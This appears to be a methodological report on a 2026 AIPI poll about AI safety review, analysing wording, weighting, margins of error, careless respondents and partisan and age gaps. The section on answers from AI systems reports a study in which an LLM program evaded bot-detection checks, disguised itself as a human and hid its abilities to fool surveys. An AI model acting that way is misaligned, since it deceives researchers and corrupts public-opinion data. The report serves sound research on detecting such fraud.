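*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Participants read either positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects, reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidizing AI adoption. A message about one benefit of AI can therefore reduce support for regulating it, even when the message makes no argument about safety or red tape.

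The seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether government or companies had control, and whether rules were national or international. The researchers averaged over many pairs judged by 14,239 respondents, about 2,000 of them American, to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

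In the conjoint experiment, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. This effect and the 48-point lead in question 15 measure different things, because a respondent in the experiment might reject a safety-first proposal for its other features, while AIPI's respondents chose between two complete packages. Even the less popular features in the experiment received average ratings above the middle of the scale.

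Safety mattered about four times as much as government control, which is the more useful result for question 15. AIPI called one option "safety review", which combines a popular goal with the less influential feature of government control, so some respondents may have chosen it mainly because of the word "safety". Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI riskier preferred safety more strongly, so reminding respondents of dangers could plausibly raise support for review.

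Neither experiment varied how long a review would delay a model or whether it would help China catch up. Other surveys have raised the argument about competition with China without randomizing who saw it. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cause the United States to lose its lead. The polling firm Change Research, where Swartz works, found a similar majority in March 2025.

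Voters still care about the race with China. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale, and 37% gave it the highest rating. Many people evidently want both leadership and rules, and their answers depend on whether a pollster makes them choose.

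An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that mentioning China changes support much. In the experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read randomly assigned messages about an AI arms race, and most of the messages had little effect on their views. But the experiment took place well before chatbots like ChatGPT, and it did not include a question about reviewing models before release.

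People can also find an objection convincing and still reject its conclusion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asks for respondents' judgment after giving them a briefing and arguments that experts on each side have checked. In August 2025, it asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favor convincing, and 74% supported the treaty. A stronger case against review in question 15 would probably have reduced support somewhat, but this result suggests that many respondents could have agreed with parts of it and still chosen review.

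### Agreement bias and opinions formed on the spot

People tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which pollsters call agreement bias, or acquiescence. Pollsters can test for it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 80% of one half agree that companies should prove a system safe before release, and 40% of the other half agree that companies should not have to, the two shares add up to 120%, so some of the agreement must come from the question format.

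In its June 2026 survey, AIPI did not do this for the three statements about controlling AI, which 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with. The *Harris AI Poll*, conducted in November 2022 for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, found that 82% of Americans supported regulating AI "to ensure adequate consumer protection". That wording gives a reason to agree and none to disagree. Two months later, a Monmouth poll found only 55% in favor of an FDA-like agency for AI.

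A closer comparison comes from Republican voters, 82% of whom agreed in ARI's polling that "Big Tech" companies developing powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves. When the AI Policy Institute asked Republicans to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 61% chose the government. The 21-point gap does not measure agreement bias, because the unpopularity of "Big Tech" surely explains part of it and a voter could distrust both companies and government. It does show why the share of voters who agree with a statement should not be treated as the share who would choose a policy.

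Question 15 avoids this problem because respondents chose between two descriptions rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. It is more exposed to a problem Rethink Priorities warned about in 2023, that polls on AI may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that do not reflect any meaningful attitude. Many respondents had probably never considered how the government should review AI models and had to form an opinion while reading the question.

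In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 38% of respondents were not sure how their state representatives should vote on SB 1047. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without listing "not sure" as an answer. The three answers add up to 99%, with 60% choosing "just right". Many people who could not say whether the bill should pass still judged its strictness, and the middle answer was easy to give.

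Lack of knowledge adds to the problem. Early research for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. The researchers then ran a pilot survey to find a definition to use consistently in their later experiments.

People's views about AI are somewhat consistent over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 adults who were surveyed in February and March and again in June and July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers, where 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second and 1 would mean a perfect match. How often people used AI is a factual question, yet its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.66. So the shifts in people's opinions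 probably reflect both ordinary inconsistency in answering surveys and real change.

In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first and 68% in the second, a difference that chance could explain. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. The public's general wish for more regulation therefore seems fairly settled, while opinion on specific questions can change quickly. People probably base their view of a policy like pre-release review partly on that general wish and partly on what the pollster tells them, so wording can affect their answers.

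### What this means for question 15

The wording and placement of question 15 probably raised support for review. The review option had "safety" in its name and no stated cost or delay. The question did not mention a new agency, which in the SB 1047 poll was much less popular than the safety measures themselves. It also described light-touch oversight as waiting for problems, and it came after questions that listed dangers from AI. Those dangers may not have made much difference, however. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

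Other features worked against review. Respondents first read about red tape and slower innovation, the question itself named no specific danger, and undecided people could answer "Not sure." A short objection like the one about red tape and innovation may have little effect, though. In 2023, YouGov tried three wordings of a question about pausing AI research, one of which included a brief opposing view. According to Rethink Priorities, support was 60% with that wording and between 58% and 61% across all three.

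The drug comparison and the attribution of both views to unnamed "officials" could each have raised or lowered support, and existing polls don't show which. Using "officials" kept Trump's name out of the question, and the 2024 results suggest that naming political figures could have changed one party's answers much more than the other's.

The SB 1047 polls give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If more detailed arguments and named critics reduced the lead in question 15 by 22 points, as they did in AIPI's poll with Ball, review would still be ahead by 26. A description like Bold Decision's could reduce the lead much more. If opponents asked about a law that makes small startups wait for permission from federal bureaucrats while Chinese companies release their models freely, they could well get a majority against it.

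## Who answered, and how precise the figures are

The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 respondents through Cint Exchange's opt-in panels, whose members usually take surveys for small rewards. Voters who had not joined such a panel could not take part, and nobody knows how likely any given voter was to be included.

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses whom to survey. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with Courtney Kennedy, then its head of survey methods, explains how Pew does this. Pew draws home addresses at random from a nationwide list, contacts people by mail and lets nobody sign up on their own. This takes much more time and money than an opt-in poll like AIPI's, which ran for two days.

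### From the panel to the percentage

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls its respondents likely voters but does not define the term in its report, web summary, toplines or crosstabs. Pollsters usually identify likely voters by asking people whether they are registered, whether they have voted before and how certain they are to vote next time. The toplines include a question about voting in 2024 but none about voting in 2026. AIPI may have asked one without publishing it. The toplines omit the question about age, for example, even though the crosstabs break down every result by age.

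AIPI's survey included attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. AIPI kept the people who failed them but gave their answers less weight. This is a defensible compromise, because an honest person can misread a check. But AIPI doesn't publish the checks, how many people failed them, or how much it reduced the weight of their answers.

AIPI then weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others', so that each group has the share of the total the pollster thinks it should. Readers can calculate the average weight for each racial group from AIPI's crosstabs.

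| Group | Respondents | Share of respondents | Share after weighting | Average weight | Chose safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 702 | 69.7% | 71% | 1.02 | 71% |
| Black | 185 | 18.4% | 11% | 0.60 | 55% |
| Hispanic | 55 | 5.5% | 11% | 2.01 | 67% |
| Asian or other | 65 | 6.5% | 7% | 1.08 | 59% |

AIPI wanted Hispanic voters to make up 11% of the sample, or about 111 people. It had 55, so each of their answers counted about twice. It also wanted about 111 Black respondents but had 185, so each of their answers was given a weight of 0.6. Adjusting every group's share in this way raised support for safety review from about 67% to 68%.

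Weighting corrects each group's share of the results, but it can't make the respondents in a group typical of it. If the 55 Hispanic respondents differ from other Hispanic voters, counting them twice doubles the influence of that difference. The 67% figure for this group also has a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

### The non-voters in a sample of likely voters

The adjustment for 2024 vote was larger. AIPI asked the 823 of its 1,007 respondents (82%) who said they had voted whom they had voted for. Weighting raised voters' share of the sample to 95%. It reduced the share of the other 184 or so, who hadn't voted or weren't sure, from 18% to about 5%, so on average each counted as less than a third of a respondent.

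This suggests that AIPI weighted its sample to match an electorate in which only about one person in twenty had skipped the 2024 election. That is a reasonable guess for a midterm year, since people who sit out a presidential election seldom vote in the next midterms. The large number of non-voters in the sample is harder to explain. AIPI may have accepted anyone who said they planned to vote in 2026, or it may have interviewed both voters and non-voters and then used weights to make the sample match likely voters. AIPI also doesn't say where its target for non-voters came from.

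Minor candidates also received an unusually large share of the reported votes. Of the 823 people who said they had voted, 61 (7%) named someone other than Trump or Harris, while such candidates received about 2% of the actual vote. Random clicking could explain the excess, because four of the six choices were minor candidates or "someone else". The weighting removed most of the excess.

These decisions had a small effect on question 15. Non-voters and minor-candidate voters together chose safety review over light-touch oversight by 52% to 24%, compared with 61% to 25% among Trump voters and 77% to 15% among Harris voters. If AIPI had left that group at 24% of the sample instead of reducing it to about 7%, about 65% would have supported review and about 21% light-touch oversight.

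### What a margin of 4.2 points means

For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people polled and p is the share giving a given answer. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a result within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 1,007 people, that margin is 3.1 percentage points.

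AIPI reports 4.2 points. The difference presumably reflects the weighting, which makes a poll less precise because the result depends more heavily on a few people whose answers count for a lot. Statisticians call this loss the design effect, and it can be worked out from the two margins:

design effect = (4.2 / 3.09)² ≈ 1.85

effective sample = 1,007 / 1.85 ≈ 545

AIPI's 1,007 interviews are about as informative as 545 interviews with randomly chosen voters. The design effect of 1.85 is an inference from the rounded margin of error, because AIPI doesn't publish the design effect or say how it calculated the margin.

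YouGov publishes more detail, so the reasoning can be checked. When weights average one, the design effect from weighting is roughly one plus the square of their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. YouGov's *Policy Support*, a January 2026 poll of 1,131 people, reports a standard deviation of 0.951 for its weights. That gives a design effect of 1.90 and a margin of 4.0 points, matching the margin YouGov reports.

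AIPI's design effect is on the high side but not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for its probability-based survey on AI in early 2026. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,012 likely voters that began on the second day of AIPI's fieldwork, has a margin of error of 3.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.44.

The published adjustments for race and 2024 vote would produce a design effect of only about 1.3, and education adds almost nothing. The rest of the design effect must come from age, from the way the adjustments combine, and from the reduced weights of people who failed attention checks. Many people may have failed them, but readers can't know unless AIPI publishes its weights.

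With an effective sample of 545, a result of 68% has a margin of error of 3.9 points, or a range of about 64% to 72%. The 48-point lead over light-touch oversight has a wider margin of about 7 points, or a range of 41 to 55 points, because when one option's share is too high, the other's tends to be too low. Percentages for a single party are less certain, with margins of about 7 points.

All of these calculations treat AIPI's sample as if it were random. The 4.2-point margin measures how much the result might vary if AIPI drew another sample from the same panels in the same way. It doesn't account for differences between panel members and other voters. If panel members were five points more favorable to government review than other voters of the same age, race, education and past vote, interviewing 100,000 of them would shrink the margin to almost nothing, but the result would still be five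 points too high.

### Careless and dishonest answers

Some panel members don't read the questions. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew test of this problem on 11,114 American adults surveyed in November 2024. They came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, which was also the original supplier of AIPI's respondents.

Pew asked about four things that almost certainly weren't true of anyone in the survey. Still, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% said they used a social media site that Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% claimed at least one. Those respondents were especially likely to describe themselves as young or Hispanic, and Pew believes these descriptions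 were often false.

Such respondents tend to say yes to everything. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of people in opt-in samples answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in probability samples. They also tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list. In the 2024 test, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 7 points across 13 questions.

Question 15 was not a yes-or-no question, so the first habit matters less for it than for AIPI's questions about supporting or opposing a proposal. The second habit may have lowered the 68%, if respondents saw the options in the same order as in the toplines, with light-touch oversight first.

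In the worst case for AIPI, if 18% of its weighted sample had answered carelessly and all of them had picked safety review, the remaining respondents would still have preferred review by 61% to 24%. If the careless respondents had all picked light-touch oversight instead, the rest would have preferred review by 83% to 2%. The true figures surely lie between these extremes, and AIPI had already reduced the weight of some careless answers.

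The results for young voters deserve more suspicion. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 53% chose safety review and 30% chose light-touch oversight, compared with 79% and 12% of those 65 and older. Young people may be less worried about AI, but careless respondents who claim to be young and click the first option would produce the same pattern. The pattern doesn't appear among Hispanic respondents, only 18% of whom chose light-touch oversight, but there were just 55 of them.

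False answers can also interfere with weighting by past vote. In Pew's test, respondents with the most obvious quality problems favored Trump over Harris by about 30 points. In a study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents favored Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them simply name the winner. AIPI's weights can give people who say they voted for Trump the right share of the sample, but weighting can't separate those who did from those who didn't.

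Pew found that checking respondents against official voter records, which would also help identify likely voters, made its data worse. Only 49% of respondents would give their name and address, and those who refused were more honest on average than those who agreed. Among the people Pew could match to a record, 12% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, compared with 7% of the full sample.

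### Answers from AI systems

AI systems can now take online surveys too, and do it better than a careless human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that does this on its own. It used OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. The program took on the age, education, party and home state of an invented person, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed one letter at a time with occasional mistakes.

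The program failed standard attention checks in only 10 of 6,000 attempts. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also hid its abilities by declining almost every task that would be hard for a person, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each and were nearly tied, so a small number of fake respondents could change the leader. The lead on Question 15 was much larger. If voters were really evenly divided, fake answers would have to make up 48% of the weighted sample, and all of them would have to choose safety review, to create the whole lead.

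Westwood showed what such a program could do but did not measure how many are taking surveys. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing a few checks is much easier than running fake accounts on a panel for months undetected. It adds that Westwood did not release the code, so others cannot test the result. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their argument applies best to companies like Prolific that keep long records on their own members. Suspicious accounts may be harder to spot on a marketplace that combines other companies' panels.

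Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for detecting AI on people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser. Five of the tests worked well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of those five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The most useful test was based on typing, because agents type too fast or too evenly, or paste text in ways that people don't.

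The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On Theorem, a service from Cint, 9 of 76 people failed (11.8%). With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 21%, and respondents on Cint Exchange may differ from those on Theorem. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text from elsewhere.

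An agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed them, but it took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for a person. It also cost $6.23 to run, so using it to collect the $1 reward would lose money. That cost is less likely to deter someone willing to pay to influence a poll, though there is no evidence that anyone did this to AIPI's.

Other research also suggests that AI agents aren't yet the main problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that agents from three companies often said they were AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in fake survey-taking, in which people share advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell account numbers. Many responses that had looked like they came from bots were from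 people abroad who knew little English.

Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did. This matters particularly for polls about AI, because if those who failed were also friendlier to AI companies, their answers would have lowered support for review. Nobody has tested this, and an AI system told to answer like an ordinary American might just as easily repeat the majority view.

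### The defense of AIPI's panel

Precautions like AIPI's do help. In Pew's test, removing people who failed the trap questions cut the share who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%, and the average effect of answer order from 7 points to 3. AIPI's checks may have been weaker or stronger than Pew's, but they would probably not have stopped a program like Westwood's.

Weighting by past vote is also a sensible precaution. AIPI's original sample had 394 Harris voters and 368 Trump voters, and the weights made the two groups equal. Without this step, a panel with too many Democrats could exaggerate support for any policy that Democrats like more. YouGov also weights by past vote, as does AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. But AP-NORC's polls are meant to represent all adults, so it uses actual 2024 turnout, which gives non-voters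 a much larger share than AIPI gave them.

The AI Policy Institute's third argument rests on a check from 2023. AIPI writes that it hired YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population, and that the results "tracked closely across items". If so, AIPI's cheaper method produced roughly the same results as a well-known pollster's.

Readers can't verify AIPI's claim from the report, which doesn't identify the questions YouGov repeated, show how far apart the results were, or link to the data. AIPI published toplines and crosstabs for other YouGov polls that year. *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* links to results from 1,001 voters in July, and *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* links to results from 1,118 voters in September. Neither release identifies its poll as the check or shows matching figures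 from AIPI's own panels.

Even a close match with YouGov would not show that the poll is accurate, because YouGov also recruits people who choose to join its panel, and both pollsters could be missing the same kinds of voters. The comparison also dates from 2023, when pollsters did not have to worry about AI agents that could take a survey unaided. AIPI could publish that comparison, but putting question 15 to a probability sample would be better.

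According to Kennedy, opt-in polls like this one may give similar results to probability polls when they measure what adults as a whole think. Serious errors tend to involve young adults and rare behaviors or beliefs. Safety review was a popular choice in the full sample, so the 68% is the kind of figure opt-in polls measure best. The results for voters under 35 are the kind most prone to serious error.

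### Likely voters, other Americans and the size of the lead

Politicians have good reason to care about likely voters, who decide whether they stay in office. But a headline about what "Americans" want, like Tech.co's, also covers tens of millions of people whom AIPI left out or gave little weight, including people who rarely vote, people who aren't registered and adults who aren't citizens.

AIPI's results suggest that these people are somewhat less keen on review, mainly because more of them are unsure. About four in ten adults in the United States, including those who aren't citizens, did not vote in 2024. If they all answered like the non-voters and minor-candidate voters in AIPI's sample, about 62% of adults would choose safety review and 22% light-touch oversight. This is a rough estimate based on 245 people, 61 of whom said they had voted for minor candidates. If AIPI had reason to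 consider the others likely to vote next time, they were unusual non-voters. Some of the 245 may also have answered carelessly.

Only a much larger error would erase the 48-point lead. The two options would be tied at 44% if AIPI had overstated support for safety review by 24 points and understated support for light-touch oversight by the same amount. Pew's test gives some idea of how far off an opt-in sample can be, because it compared one with a known result. Trump beat Harris by about 2 points, but the full sample had them tied, and the worst of the screened versions had Harris ahead by 7, an error of about 9 points in the lead. Opinion on an unfamiliar policy could be harder to measure than a past vote, but the error would have to be about five times as large to erase AIPI's lead.

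The finding that a majority supports review is less secure than the finding that supporters outnumber opponents. Support among likely voters would drop to 50% if the poll overstated it by 18 points. Among all adults, a 12-point overstatement would be enough, if the rough estimate of 62% is right. Panel bias alone probably isn't that large, but the question's wording and the questions before it could add to its effect.

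## How far Democrats, Republicans and independents agree

In question 15, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents chose formal review. The Miami Herald article could fairly describe "bipartisan support" because majorities of both parties chose review. But "bipartisan" can also mean that the parties support a policy about equally, and support among Democrats was 12 points higher than among Republicans.

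Democrats were more likely than Republicans or independents to favor review, even with undecided voters excluded. Among people who picked a side, about 84% of Democrats chose review, compared with 73% of both Republicans and independents. Among all voters, including the undecided, 24% of Republicans, 23% of independents and 15% of Democrats chose light-touch oversight.

### How certain the 12-point gap is

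AIPI gives one margin of error for the whole sample and says only that the margins for subgroups are wider. The AP-NORC Center (2026) published a separate margin for each party group in a poll that began on the second day of AIPI's fieldwork. Readers can estimate AIPI's party margins from its crosstabs if they assume that the AIPI survey's design effect of about 1.85 applies equally to each party.

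| Group | Respondents | Effective sample | Chose safety review | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 362 | 196 | 76% | 6.0 points |
| Republicans | 339 | 183 | 64% | 7.0 points |
| Independents and others | 305 | 165 | 63% | 7.4 points |

Each group's majority holds even after allowing for sampling error. The low end of the range is 57% for Republicans and 56% for independents.

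The gap between the parties is less certain than either party's figure, because both figures could be off:

margin of the gap = √(6.0² + 7.0²) ≈ 9.2 points

Democrats were very probably more supportive of review than Republicans, by somewhere between roughly 3 and 21 points. The one-point difference between Republicans and independents is too small to show that the two groups differ.

The independent column also includes people who called themselves "something else". They make up about 9% of it, so support among actual independents could be anywhere from 59% to 69%. When AIPI asked everyone in this column which party they leaned toward, 29% named the Democrats, 33% the Republicans and 38% neither. AP-NORC counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, so its party figures aren't directly comparable with AIPI's.

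### AIPI's claim that the differences are "negligible"

In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute titled its chapter on party affiliation "Partisan differences are negligible" and called an 11-point gap on export controls the widest in the study. But the institute's topline results show five wider gaps.

| Question | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
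| 35 | No new local data centers, over data centers with AI guardrails | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| 33 | No new local data centers, over data centers with no AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| 14 | Focus on safety review, over AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| 15 | Safety review, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| 21 | Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | 11 |

AIPI called 11 points the widest gap, but four pages earlier in the same report it printed the 63% and 49% from question 33, a gap of 14 points. Its chart comparing the parties covers 15 measures but none of the five gaps wider than 11 points. For formal review, the chapter uses question 12, in which 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were in favor. It omits the 12-point gap between the parties on nearly the same policy three questions later.

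AIPI made a similar mistake about Republicans. It titled a chart "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but the chart shows only eight measures. Republican support for others was lower: 64% for safety review in question 15, 62% for required review, 62% for a focus on safety review, 61% for government-led standards and 49% for shared international safety standards. The last two figures appear in the chart on the previous page. In the text beside the Republican chart, AIPI limits its claim to the measures "in this set".

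The partisan gaps in AIPI's poll are small by the standards of American politics. Democrats and Republicans were within six points of each other on most of the 15 measures in AIPI's chart. By comparison, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats in the same survey approved of Trump's performance as president.

But this survey is too small to show that a difference is negligible. The two-point Republican lead in question 12 has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from a Republican lead of about 12 points to a Democratic lead of about 8.

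Other researchers have described another 12-point gap just as generously. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* calls the parties "of one mind" because 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. The researchers add that party had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for ideology can hide a difference between the parties.

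### Why the gap changes from question to question

The parties' positions varied a good deal from question to question on testing and review before release. The last column compares respondents by their 2024 vote instead of the party they named.

| Question | Officials mentioned before the choice | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Party gap | Gap by 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
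| 11 | The federal government | 56% | 65% | 56% | Republicans +9 | Trump voters +1 |
| 12 | White House officials | 64% | 66% | 65% | Republicans +2 | Harris voters +4 |
| 13 | None | 70% | 62% | 62% | Democrats +8 | Harris voters +12 |
| 14 | Executive branch leaders and other officials | 74% | 62% | 70% | Democrats +12 | Harris voters +17 |
| 15 | Unnamed officials on both sides | 76% | 64% | 63% | Democrats +12 | Harris voters +16 |
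| 31 | Congress | 72% | 72% | 69% | None | Harris voters +3 |

Republicans led Democrats by 9 points on question 11 but trailed them by 12 on question 15. This 21-point swing is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 13 points even if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated.

Almost all of the change between the two questions was among Democrats, whose support rose by 20 points. Republican support stayed between 62% and 66%. The pattern is even clearer by past vote. Among Trump voters, 61% backed the government's role in both questions, while support among Harris voters rose from 60% to 77%.

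Distrust of Trump, which may explain the low figure in question 11, could also explain the whole pattern. A Democrat might like the idea of review but not want this administration to run it. Question 12 mentioned the White House, while question 15 referred only to "officials". Question 14 also fits this explanation, because AIPI attributed the case for faster AI development to leaders in the executive branch, which gave Democrats who opposed the administration another reason to choose review.

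Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the two parties were about equally worried about AI, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to regulate it. Many Democrats therefore seem to have doubted the United States as a regulator more than the idea of regulation.

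Attitudes to AI may also depend on which party is in power. In the daily tracking data of *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

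An older poll allows a rough comparison with opinion under a Democratic president. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters ... Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI* reports 69% support for Biden's order, including 64% of Republicans and 65% of independents, so Democratic support must have been above 69%. Republicans supported Biden's order about as much as the one that question 12 attributed to Trump's White House, while Democratic support was at least five points higher for Biden's. This is consistent with Democrats reacting to who is in charge, but the two orders also had different contents, and AI had advanced a great deal in between.

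The June survey can't test the explanation, because AIPI changed several other things at the same time:

- In questions 11, 12 and 31, respondents supported or opposed a single proposal. In questions 13 to 15, they chose between review and a lighter approach. A Republican could like government testing and still prefer to leave companies alone when offered the choice.
- Question 11 was about national security. Republicans were also more favorable than Democrats to export controls and to cybersecurity requirements for AI developers (71% to 65%).
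- Women made up 64% of AIPI's Democrats and 47% of its Republicans. They were less supportive than men in question 11 and more supportive in question 15, which accounts for two or three points of the 21-point swing.

An older disagreement about regulation probably also contributes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which analyzes surveys from 2022 and 2023, found Republican officials less supportive of regulating how AI is deployed, after adjusting for age, education, gender and race. Biden was president then, so distrust of Trump's administration can't have caused that gap.

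AIPI could settle much of this by telling a random half of respondents that the Trump administration would run the review and the other half that an unnamed federal agency would, while keeping everything else the same.

### Experiments on party cues

A party cue is information about which party or politician supports a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) tested these cues in two experiments on a made-up trade agreement. People became significantly less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Democrats who read that a Republican White House was considering AI review received a similar cue.

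Party cues may matter less when people see them in ordinary news. Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues*, prepared versions of 70 real articles about political proposals with and without the party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Effects of that size could explain a few points of the Democratic shift in AIPI's survey, but perhaps not 20.

There is less direct evidence on AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favored Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favored Democratic candidates who would do the same. The experiment measured support for candidates, so it does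 not show whether a policy loses support when the other party proposes it. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment varied whether governments or companies wrote the rules, but not which party was in government.

Two polls from May 2026 suggest that mentioning the administration does not turn voters against review. The Institute for Family Studies' *Voters overwhelmingly support White House draft executive order* (2026) reports 82% support for White House vetting of AI models, with majorities in both parties. In a poll by ARI, 77% of Republicans supported a testing plan attributed to Trump by name. Neither result shows how many Democrats would have been in favor if the question had not mentioned the White House.

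Questions that compare politicians divide the parties far more. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

AI may be too new for most voters to know their party's position. *How new issues become polarized* attributes legislators' early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established party cues. If Democratic and Republican leaders took clearly opposing positions on required review, the 12-point gap could grow quickly.

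### Age divides voters more than party does

On question 15, the youngest and oldest voters differed by 26 points, more than twice the gap between the parties. The margin of error for the age gap is about 11 points, so the true difference is probably between 15 and 37 points.

| Support for | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for security risks (question 11) | 51% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
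| Formal safety review (12) | 44% | 69% | 66% | 74% |
| Required over voluntary review (13) | 50% | 62% | 67% | 74% |
| Safety review over light-touch oversight (15) | 53% | 67% | 66% | 79% |
| A bill requiring companies to test (31) | 46% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Establishing CAISI in law (32) | 41% | 61% | 65% | 78% |

Support for required review was lower among voters under 35 (50%) than among voters overall (65%). AIPI acknowledged this and wrote that young people's preferences "soften but do not reverse", which is accurate because more young voters supported than opposed every policy in the table. But AIPI didn't mention that support among young voters fell below half in questions 12, 31 and 32. It also presented the 32-point age difference in concern about AI as the study's widest split, although the gaps in questions 31 and 32 were both 37 points.

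Party can't explain the age difference, since Democrats made up 39% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest. Race explains a little of it. White respondents were more likely to choose safety review, and they made up half of the youngest group and 90% of the oldest. Race alone would produce an age gap of about four points on question 15.

Careless answers, which are especially common among online survey respondents who say they are young, could explain some of the rest. Question 26 allows a rough check. The toplines list "no regulation" as its first option, and only 8% of the youngest group chose it, so at most 8% could have picked the first option every time. If careless respondents instead chose at random among the three answers, they made up at most about 24% of the group. In either case, removing them would raise young voters' support for safety review from 53% to only 58% or 59%,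 still some 20 points below the oldest group.

A Fox News poll found a similar pattern on a broader question. Among voters under 30, 66% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and older. Democrats and Republicans differed by only six points, 83% to 77%.

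## What other surveys found on testing and review before release

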